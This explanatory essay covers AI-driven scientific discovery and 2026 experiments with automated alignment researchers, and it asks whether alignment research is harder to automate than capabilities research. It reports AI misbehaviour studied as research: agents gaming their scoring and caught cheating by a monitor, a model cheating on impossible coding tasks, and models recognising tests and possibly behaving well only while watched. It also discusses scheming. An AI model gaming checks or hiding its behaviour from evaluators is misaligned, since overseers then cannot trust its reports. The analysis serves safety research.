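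Success is easy to check reliably in all three of METR's areas. Testing shows whether a vulnerability works, a proof checker verifies proofs, and timing the entries decides a speed contest. Problems like these are outcome-gradable, meaning a trusted measure can score success automatically. AI sped up discovery far more in some of these areas than in others, so being outcome-gradable can't fully explain the speedups.

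Spending may be a large part of the explanation. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Secrecy may be another part, since AI companies have a strong reason to keep faster training methods to themselves, and Anthropic limits how much its public model Fable 5 will help with developing frontier models. The optimisation problems may also be harder for models or have less room left for improvement. METR lists most of these possibilities and doesn't choose between them.

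Software vulnerabilities would be a good place to measure duplicated effort among AI agents. Public databases give each flaw one number however many people find it, so they don't show how often the same flaw is found more than once. But software maintainers see every report, including duplicates. If they published the share of valid reports that repeat an earlier one, and how that share changes as more agents search the same program, researchers could estimate how quickly adding agents leads to duplicated work.

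### What shared training does to the evidence

When two people with different educations make the same discovery, it suggests that many others could have made it too. Two language models have much more in common than two people, because companies train them with similar methods on largely the same books, papers and websites. When two models make the same discovery, it is therefore weaker evidence that the state of knowledge made the discovery inevitable.

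How much weaker depends on how correlated the models' successes are. Suppose a discovery is either easy, so that anyone who tries has an 80 percent chance of making it, or hard, with a 10 percent chance. A single success is 8 times as likely if the discovery is easy as if it is hard, and two independent successes are 64 times as likely. Now suppose the second searcher sometimes gets the same result as the first because the two approach problems in similar ways.

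| How often the second searcher repeats the first | How many times likelier two successes are if the discovery is easy |
|---|---|
| Never | 64 |
| 10% of the time | 35 |
| 50% of the time | 13 |
| Always | 8 |

Even a 10 percent overlap removes almost half of the weight. In the last row, the second success adds nothing to the first.

The two groups working on unclonable encryption must be near the bottom of this table. They used the same model, and one member of each group had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. But they worked differently. Seyoon Ragavan let the model run in two-hour stretches and redirected it in between, while Ananth and Amit Sahai used a system that made models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years before without success. The model was the main thing that had changed since then, and as Ananth pointed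 out, everyone else had access to it too.

The refutations of ETH came from two different companies' models, which should put them higher up, but nobody knows how high. Researchers have begun to test how alike models' ideas are. Bao and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists judge AI ideas derived from the scientists' own papers. In another experiment that year, models from different companies converged on similar hypotheses. Shared training could cause such convergence, but so could evidence that points mostly in one direction. Comparing the models with human scientists who start from the same material would help separate these causes. If the scientists proposed many different hypotheses and the models didn't, that would suggest the models agree more because of their training than because of the evidence.

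A cleaner test would be to train two models on separate halves of the scientific literature and give them the same open problems. Discoveries that both models made would then be much more like those of Bernoulli and Seki, who worked in mathematical cultures with no known contact. The difficulty is that each half would leave out ideas that the other half depends on.

A forecast of what AI will discover depends more on whether models that reason in similar ways fail on the same problems than on whether humans would have made the same discoveries, which may not matter much. If ten models each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 10 percent. OpenAI's model left about nine tenths of its 4,000 problems unsolved. Giving the same list to other companies'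 models, with the same amount of computing, would show how many of those problems only one kind of model can solve.

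## 2026: experiments with automated alignment researchers

Historians can rarely count the failed attempts at a discovery, but a company that runs research agents can record every idea they try. Anthropic did this in 2026 in two experiments with teams of automated alignment researchers (AARs). The records show how often copies of one model settle on the same idea, and what happened when Anthropic tried to get them to pursue different ones.

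### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set a team of AARs to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker model that makes mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

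PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is 60 percent, the student is 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task about people's preferences between chatbot replies. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. They came up with methods, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that they communicated only through forum posts. The copies reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

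The comparison favours the agents because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and check their scores on the test data as often as they liked. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to suit that data. Applying the methods to other tasks was a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double the human baseline. Another method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

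Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 and another method 0.93. The failed transfer is a warning about results from small models, but it didn't test the agents' best method.

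### Nine agents, a few ideas

Each agent on the team that reached 0.97 started with a different and deliberately vague direction, which helped the agents pursue different ideas. The directions included using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and giving some training examples more weight than others. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without any directions.

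To compare the teams, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i. If every agent is working in the same family, H is 0 bits. If the ideas are spread evenly over eight families, H is 3 bits.

The agents without directions soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Despite this convergence, the team without directions still scored a little under 0.69, almost triple the human baseline.

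The shared forum can't be the only cause of the crowding, because copies of one model seem to propose the same kinds of ideas before they see each other's results. In an earlier trial, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and that pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

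Other research suggests that interaction can make this worse. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that closely linked agents lost diversity when generating ideas for AI research. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes one study in which interaction alone, without shared training, made agents converge. It also describes a study that found convergence across more than 70 models and attributed it to the way companies train them on human feedback. If that explanation is right, mixing models from different companies would help less than hoped.

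### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues followed in August with a larger study of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Teams of five AARs, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Four other agents first wrote them a survey of published methods. Each AAR then repeatedly chose a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and posted the result and code to a shared forum and leaderboard. Each run lasted up to 48 hours, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures.

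Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80, 50 and 20 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43 percent, but if it makes no progress on one of them, it scores zero. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

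The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, with the smallest share for sycophancy and the largest for reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while each AAR result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring especially penalizes people who get only one try, because failing to make progress on any one benchmark reduces the whole score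 to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

How large the agents' advantage looks depends on which human proposals they are compared with. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, averaged over the best methods from several runs, while the human researchers closed 20 percent, averaged over all six of their proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that agents, at about $4 an hour, could find promising methods for people to refine.

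In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best training set of about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's full training. These figures cover only the ten failures that the study measured.

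Both the April and August studies used problems whose outcomes could be scored. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is unusually well suited to automation, and the title of Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, states a similar limit. Some agents in both studies exploited the scoring, and in the August study a monitor caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts. Neither study covers research where nobody can score success reliably, which is the main focus of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

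### Convergence on the literature

In August, the agents working on a given failure mostly chose the same training method. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 percent were to use preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For seven of the ten failures, one type of training accounted for at least 88 percent of the proposals.

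Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. That is plausible, because the agents' favourite method differed from one failure to another, which a fixed tendency of the model wouldn't explain. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents also switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, when it began to do better. But the April agents converged on similar methods without a prepared survey, so it would be useful to know whether the August agents would have chosen the same methods without one.

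These percentages also depend on how broadly one describes a method, which was Schmookler's objection to lists of inventions. All 44 proposals for reward hacking used the same type of training. But when Chen and colleagues sorted the proposals into narrower families, reward hacking was one of three failures on which the agents kept exploring until the end, so a team that looks uniform on one measure can look fairly diverse on another.

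On deception, the best human proposal and the best AAR method had the same central idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The AAR method paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, while the human proposal concentrated on prompts where the model gave in to the pressure.

This could count as a multiple between a person and an AI, but both proposals cite the same two papers, one on consistency training and one on reducing sycophancy. The human researchers could also use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas, although the concept had to be their own. The case is good evidence that shared inputs can lead a person and an AI to similar ideas, but weaker evidence that they reached those ideas independently.

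### How much was recombination?

Chen and colleagues had three Claude models rate ideas from 1 to 100 for how surprising they would be to someone who knew the literature. A score of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a less obvious adaptation that still uses known parts.

| Ideas | Average surprise score |
|---|---|
| Typical AAR proposal | 33 |
| Winning AAR methods | 36 |
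| Human proposals | 42 |

By this measure, both the agents and the people mostly recombined existing techniques, and the people did so slightly less predictably. Claude models may not be good judges of what would surprise a human researcher, but the averages fit the content of the proposals. About half of the 1,601 methods used the same data mixture of filled-in templates, a public dataset and the model's own output.

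Obvious combinations can be valuable. When Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers for sycophancy, the agents closed at most 6 percent of the gap. Allowing them to add self-distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7 percent. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4 percent by combining two techniques already in the literature. They steered the frozen copy's internal activity away from sycophancy, then trained the model to match it.

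The April methods are similar, even the ones that looked strange. Wen and colleagues call one of them, Overlap Density, "alien". It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit how the strong model groups similar examples. Its components include logistic regression and a comparison with nearest neighbours, which are textbook statistics, but using them together for this purpose was unfamiliar.

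Chen and colleagues also tested whether forcing the agents to be more original would help. In two extra runs, a judge rejected every proposal with a surprise score of 60 or below. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent without the filter. On power seeking, it closed 41 percent with or without the filter.

The results reversed in Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. The more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely safer than no training. With only one filtered run per failure, this is weak evidence either way. The runs do show that the agents can produce less obvious ideas if something stops them from using their first choices.

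### Why separate directions helped in April but not in August

The August study also varied the agents' starting points. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one human idea, and seven in which each agent got a different one. The three kinds of team performed about equally well, though those without human ideas did slightly better. Across all seven failures, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

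| | April | August, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Starting point for each agent | A vague direction | A detailed human proposal |
| Shared survey of the literature | No | Yes |
| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 |
| Did the agents stay spread out? | Yes | No, they converged within about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Faster progress and a higher final score | None detected |

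The simplest explanation is that the August agents' ideas didn't stay different for long. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits of diversity, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. That difference disappeared after about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is equivalent to having 92 percent of ideas in one family and the rest in another.

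The set-up made this likely. Agents had to give the human idea a fair try but could then abandon it, and they looked at the leaderboard before every new attempt. The experiment therefore tested whether a varied start helps, and provides much less evidence about whether lasting variety would.

The kind of direction may matter too. In April, Wen and colleagues found that vague directions worked much better than a pool of specific ideas written in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. The human proposals in August were specific, down to the training data. An agent that must start by implementing someone else's plan may spend its early attempts learning that the plan doesn't work.

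Diversity is also worth less when the obvious choice is a good one. Suppose there are nine families of methods, only one of them contains an excellent method, and each agent working in that family has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If nine agents each take a different family, their chance of success is 30 percent. If all nine work in the same family, their chance is 96 percent when it is the right one and zero otherwise. Choosing the same family is therefore better whenever that family has more than about a 31 percent chance of being right.

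A good survey of the literature raises that chance. The sycophancy experiment suggests that the popular approach was much better than ordinary fine-tuning, so little was lost when nearly every proposal used it. In April, the popular approach was self-training, but the team that spread out over different approaches found something better.

Chen and colleagues also report that how broadly the agents explored didn't correlate with performance. This is weaker evidence against diversity than it sounds, because they compared diversity over the course of a run with the best score so far, which can never fall. Diversity stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, but scores would have risen whether or not it was helping. The agents also reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run, but early gains are usually the easiest.

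*FML-bench* (2025) is more useful because it compared different research agents running on the same language model. The agents that explored more widely tended to do better. When the agent stayed the same and the model changed, breadth of exploration was not decisive, presumably because a better model helps in many other ways.

Finally, the April difference could partly be luck, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team with directions and one without. Agents on a team read each other's posts, so one early discovery can improve the whole team's result, and nine agents don't count as nine independent trials. The August jailbreak experiment, with seven teams of each kind, is firmer evidence for the narrower point that detailed human proposals didn't help.

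### The survey and the forum

A shared forum can reduce duplication by showing agents what others have already tried, but it can also draw them all towards whichever approach is doing best. Chen and colleagues tested the forum's overall effect by removing parts of the system and rerunning the sycophancy search.

| Internet | Literature survey | Forum and leaderboard | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
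|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points. When the agents had no internet access, removing the survey lowered it by almost nine. Both results make sense if the agents mostly build on existing work, from the literature or from each other.

However, each row is a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gaps in the table. Removing internet access raised the score by six points, as much as removing the forum lowered it. It is hard to see why access to more information would hurt that much, so the forum's apparent benefit could easily be noise as well.

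### What a narrow search can miss

Agents' convergence on one approach may be harmful even if their score keeps rising. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated loops in which a language model repeatedly edits a training program and keeps the edits that improve a score. Over 500 rounds, the edits kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. By round 300, the gains on the score being optimised were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests.

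The same researchers then built a version that favoured neglected kinds of edit and rejected near-repeats. It kept more of its variety, and more of its gains carried over to tests that no part of the system had used, without slowing progress on the main score. It also returned to an earlier program when its results on a separate test fell too far behind, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. But the result suggests one way to reconcile the two Anthropic studies. Diversity might do little for the score that agents are optimising but still make their methods more likely to work elsewhere.

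There are hints of this in the August data. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the Petri audit as the winner, so the later benchmark improvements brought no measurable gain in safety on that audit. On prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), the top method did only slightly better than one from the middle. Chen and colleagues checked just four methods for each of these failures and don't claim to know whether the returns really flatten.

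Developers are already trying to make agents less conformist. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewer asks whether an agent is merely following the leaderboard, lists up to three technical assumptions that everyone is relying on, and advises the agent how to challenge them. Advice like this could keep agents' approaches different for longer than giving them different starting ideas does.

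### Measuring duplication

Neither Anthropic study varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same, so neither gives a value for λ, the duplication exponent. In another part of the August study, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of 112 further submissions beat it.

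Twelve submissions scored higher than the winner, but Chen and colleagues rejected all of them for making the model refuse too many harmless requests. So although this looks like a field running out of a fixed pool of results, the agents still had ways to raise the score. They had failed to find one that raised it further without making the model less helpful.

The run without a forum may contain the best data on duplication. Its five agents couldn't see one another's results, so when two of them had the same idea, neither had copied the other. But they shared a model and a literature survey, as many future AI researchers would. Trammell proposed an experiment with larger and larger teams, and the share of successful ideas that only one of these five agents had would be a useful starting point for it.

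## 2022 to 2026: is alignment research easier or harder to automate than capabilities research?

Anthropic's automated researchers worked on alignment problems that a benchmark can score. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark, and people disagree about whether AI will speed it up as soon as it speeds up capabilities research. AI companies' plans depend on the answer. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a term Carlsmith uses for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, notes that OpenAI's 2023 plan called for "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run on vast amounts of computing power.

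### Clean scores and second chances

Lermen expects capabilities research to speed up more than alignment research because its results are easier to score. When SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, came out in 2024, the best publicly reported model solved about 20 percent of the problems. By early 2026, several had passed 85 percent. An automated researcher can keep trying to raise a score like that for as long as its computers run. Alignment researchers would have to agree on how to define and score honesty or corrigibility (accepting correction from people) before an automated researcher could work on them in the same way.

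Alignment scores may also be easier to fake than capability scores. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well until the test is over, whereas a model that can't fix a bug will fail a fair test of bug fixing. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos model during tests, it found signs in 29 percent of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, though its output mentioned this in only about 1 percent.

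The contrast is less sharp in practice, because models cheat on capability tests too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks. Such cheating can mislead a capabilities team until somebody uses the software and finds that it doesn't work.

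*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients. A company that wants profitable AI can get fairly direct feedback at tolerable risk by selling the product and seeing how much money it makes. The direct test of whether a superhuman AI is aligned is to deploy it and see what it does, and there may be no second attempt. Rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers is safer, but the resulting research may be flawed in ways the reviewers miss.

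Being able to redo failed work makes a large difference. Suppose a company develops ten generations of AI, and each has a 3 percent chance of a serious mistake that nobody notices before release. If a mistake only makes the product worse, the company can redo that generation, which adds an average of about a third of a generation's work across all ten. If a mistake is irreversible, the company has a 74 percent chance of getting through all ten without one.

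Developers don't have to jump from today's models to superhuman ones, though. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation helps assess a slightly more capable successor, and they accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. How much Griffin's asymmetry matters therefore depends on how well methods carry over from one generation to the next. The evidence so far from Anthropic's automated researchers is mixed. Their August methods carried over to larger models, but one of their April methods didn't carry over to a production model.

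### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research are scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The research has to end in a judgement about how likely the next model is to be scheming, and a company has to make that judgement before it can find out whether the model is.

They call tasks like this "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say how. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the result is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity changed their minds.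 Physicists could correct this mistake because hypotheses in physics are easy to test. Researchers in fields like psychology correct their mistakes less reliably, and alignment researchers might not correct theirs until after a company has released the model.

People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to catch. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An AI will also make some strange mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

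Combining the evidence is another source of error. In one of their examples, ten papers each suggest that a new model isn't scheming, but all ten may assume the same theory of how models behave. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming was 20 percent beforehand, and each paper's result would be half as likely if the model were scheming as if it weren't. Ten independent papers lower the chance to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers would then get the same results whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40. Treating the papers as independent therefore underestimates the risk about a hundredfold, even if all ten reported their results correctly. Multiples found by copies of one model raise the same difficulty.

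One reader of the paper replied that people will know AI research contains errors and will discount it. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. If so, the main harm would be lost productivity, which is better than false confidence. Alignment research would still fall behind capabilities research, because a capabilities team can run a new training method and see whether it works.

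People may have to check automated alignment research in any case. *Automation collapse* argues that if developers validate this research empirically, people will still have to do the safety assurance, much as they would for a human-designed method. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read.

### Finding the right question

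*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the bottleneck comes earlier, in turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to answer. It divides alignment research into four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Train a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
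| Open-ended work in one field | Design a new test for sycophancy | AI could handle week-long experimental tasks by mid-2027 |
| Formalisation | Define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI's help, and no big change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Decide which research directions are worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa's main evidence is that three of five research agendas explicitly state that the right precise questions haven't been found. Africa calls the quantitative evidence about formalisation thin and knows of no good benchmark for it, so the 18-month figure is a guess.

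Another of Africa's guesses already looks too cautious. Africa thought AI might automate well-specified mathematics 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning, but OpenAI's October results came less than seven months after the essay. But people had already stated those problems precisely, so the results are little evidence about automating formalisation. Logical induction, the method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, required both formalising the problem and solving it. A proof checker could confirm that the method meets the chosen standard for good reasoning, but not that the standard is the right one.

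*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers limit alignment research more than a shortage of intelligence does. It argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity and that more capable AI will not automatically mean more alignment research. The paper disputes a "big" version of the claim for automated alignment, which it attributes to others. In that version, a lack of AI capability limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI gets more dangerous. On this basis, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

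We would expect the critical period if output kept doubling. If alignment output doubled every four months, 65 percent of all the work ever done would fall in the last six months and 88 percent in the last twelve. If institutions kept output from doubling faster than every two years, only 29 percent would fall in the last twelve months. If the paper is right, a plan that leaves most of the work to the final year could fail badly.

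Anthropic's experiments give the paper some support. Before Chen and colleagues could start their agents, people had to choose and validate benchmarks for ten failures, isolate the test data and set up monitors for cheating. But some barriers may be easy to remove. Africa reports that Anthropic blamed its remaining difficulties with automation on agents having too little context and too few tools, which shared documents and better software can partly fix.

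### Alignment as ordinary science

Carlsmith is more optimistic about most of this work. The essay sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a score improved. They judge "normal science" by whether the experiment was good, whether the explanation fits the data and what new results it predicts. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor proofs can settle the matter in time, so people can only think and argue.

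These categories describe how people check the work, not how much thought it took. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because experiments and mathematics could test it. Much alignment research, such as the work on emergent misalignment, is normal science by this definition.

Alignment researchers can look inside a model and rerun it as often as they like, whereas neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. This could change if ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, turned out to produce scheming models and researchers had to test alternatives to it.

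Companies will also spend money on solving many of the same evaluation problems, because a model that cheats on tests or flatters its users is a nuisance in capabilities research, drug discovery and business planning. Carlsmith sees limits to how much this helps. Trusting a flattering AI may waste a training run in capabilities research, but a company that trusts a flawed safety argument may not get a chance to correct the mistake. The solutions might also come too late if companies automate AI research before other sciences.

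People's record is much weaker for conceptual work, and Carlsmith proposes using automated experiments to find better ways of checking it. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can recover those results with the model's help. They could similarly test forecasting on events after the training data ends.

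A critic of the essay pointed out that people can often verify a flaw that an AI finds in an argument, but can't verify the AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that capabilities research has a similar problem, since nobody knows which better network designs a model has failed to suggest. But a company that misses a better design loses some efficiency, whereas a missing consideration can make a safety argument worthless. The string theory test would help only if success at recovering known results also predicted success at noticing what everyone has missed.

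### A forecast from seven factors

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which areas of AI research will be the first to progress ten times as fast as they do today. It scores five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI should speed up the work sooner. The scores combine the author's judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The last column below shows how much each factor adds to the capabilities areas' lead over the safety areas.

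| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
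| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Overall | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

The forecast cites clearer feedback as a main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first. But safety research needs less computing power, which cancels most of that advantage. Nearly all of capabilities research's remaining lead comes from insight, incentives and scheming. The scheming scores are hard to interpret because future AI systems may not scheme at all. Leaving scheming out reduces the lead to 0.9.

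The averages also hide a lot of overlap between the two groups:

| Research area | Type | Overall score | Clear feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | Capabilities | 7.35 | 7.50 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 | 9.12 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 | 6.00 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 | 7.38 |
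| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 | 3.62 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | Safety | 5.78 | 4.38 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 | 3.88 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 | 7.50 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge AI's work) | Safety | 4.76 | 3.88 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 | 1.38 |

Three safety areas score higher than pre-training algorithms, where experiments need enormous computers. Alignment theory has the lowest score, and even that is probably too high. Almost three of its four points come from needing no computing power, which is little help if nobody can tell whether the research succeeded. The score is a weighted average, so a strength in one factor can make up for a fatal weakness in another.

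A commenter challenged the forecast's nearly equal task-length scores for safety and capabilities research. The commenter argued that once AI can do most week-long tasks, measuring whether a new model is better may take weeks, because easier tests no longer distinguish it from the old one. Much safety research could still use short tasks. The commenter made exceptions for efficiency research, where the model's abilities stay the same, and for pre-training, which already has a good quick measure. The forecaster was happy to defer to the commenter on this.

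Chen and colleagues have the opposite worry, that alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run was short, but some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Both arguments could be right, since each is about testing models on long tasks. But a capabilities team knows what it is looking for, while a safety team may have to run many long tests before a rare failure appears.

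The forecast took about a week to make and comes with a warning that its weights are very uncertain. It assumes that progress continues with today's kind of language model and, by its own account, becomes much less relevant if the next big advance is as different as the transformer was. It also leaves out how well research in each area can proceed in parallel, which is what the duplication exponent measures.

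### What multiples add

If discoveries follow from shared inputs, AI should do best where those inputs are available, people agree on the problem, and someone can recognise the answer. Alignment research varies a lot on all three conditions. Work on speeding up training is a useful comparison from the capabilities side.

| Research | Are the inputs published? | Do people agree on the problem? | Would they recognise a correct answer? |
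|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training | Partly, since companies keep methods secret | Yes | Yes, by timing the run |
| Scored alignment experiments | Mostly | Yes, once they accept a benchmark | On the benchmark, yes |
| Interpretability | Methods mostly, but not the leading models themselves | Partly | Partly, by changing the model and watching the effect |
| Conceptual alignment | Arguments mostly, but not the intuitions behind them | Often not | Often not |

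Alignment experiments with a measurable score look most like the crowded problems on which human scientists make simultaneous discoveries. Inoculation prompting is the best example, since both groups built on the same published results and could measure whether the method worked. Chen and colleagues' agents had similar advantages, but only on concerns that someone had already turned into a test.

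Interpretability is harder to classify. The two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders suggest that the inputs were available and that at least some researchers agreed on what to try. Researchers can also check part of an explanation. If they think an internal feature represents a city, they can suppress it and see whether the model stops mentioning the city. But a feature can have the predicted effect without representing exactly what they think it does. SAEBench, a sparse autoencoder benchmark that Lermen mentions, scores methods on a small model, and a high score there doesn't establish that anyone could find a hidden goal in a large one.

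Soares's account suggests that there is little agreement in conceptual work. An AI could read all the published arguments and still fail to identify which to pursue, and many copies of it might choose the same direction for the same bad reason.

Independent rediscovery can serve as a check when no score exists. If two people with different training formalise deception in the same way, that is some reason to think the definition captures something real. Independent duplication may therefore be more valuable in conceptual research than elsewhere. Copies of one model aren't independent enough to provide much of a check, which is an argument for keeping human researchers and models from different companies working separately on the same question.

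Agreement and a trusted measure aren't always enough either, since METR found no clear acceleration in the public contests to speed up training.

### Recombination or verification?

Four examples suggest that how soon AI automates a field depends more on whether answers can be checked than on whether discoveries mostly recombine existing ideas. Recombination might seem more important because models are trained on so many of those ideas.

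| | People can check the result | People can't reliably check the result |
|---|---|---|
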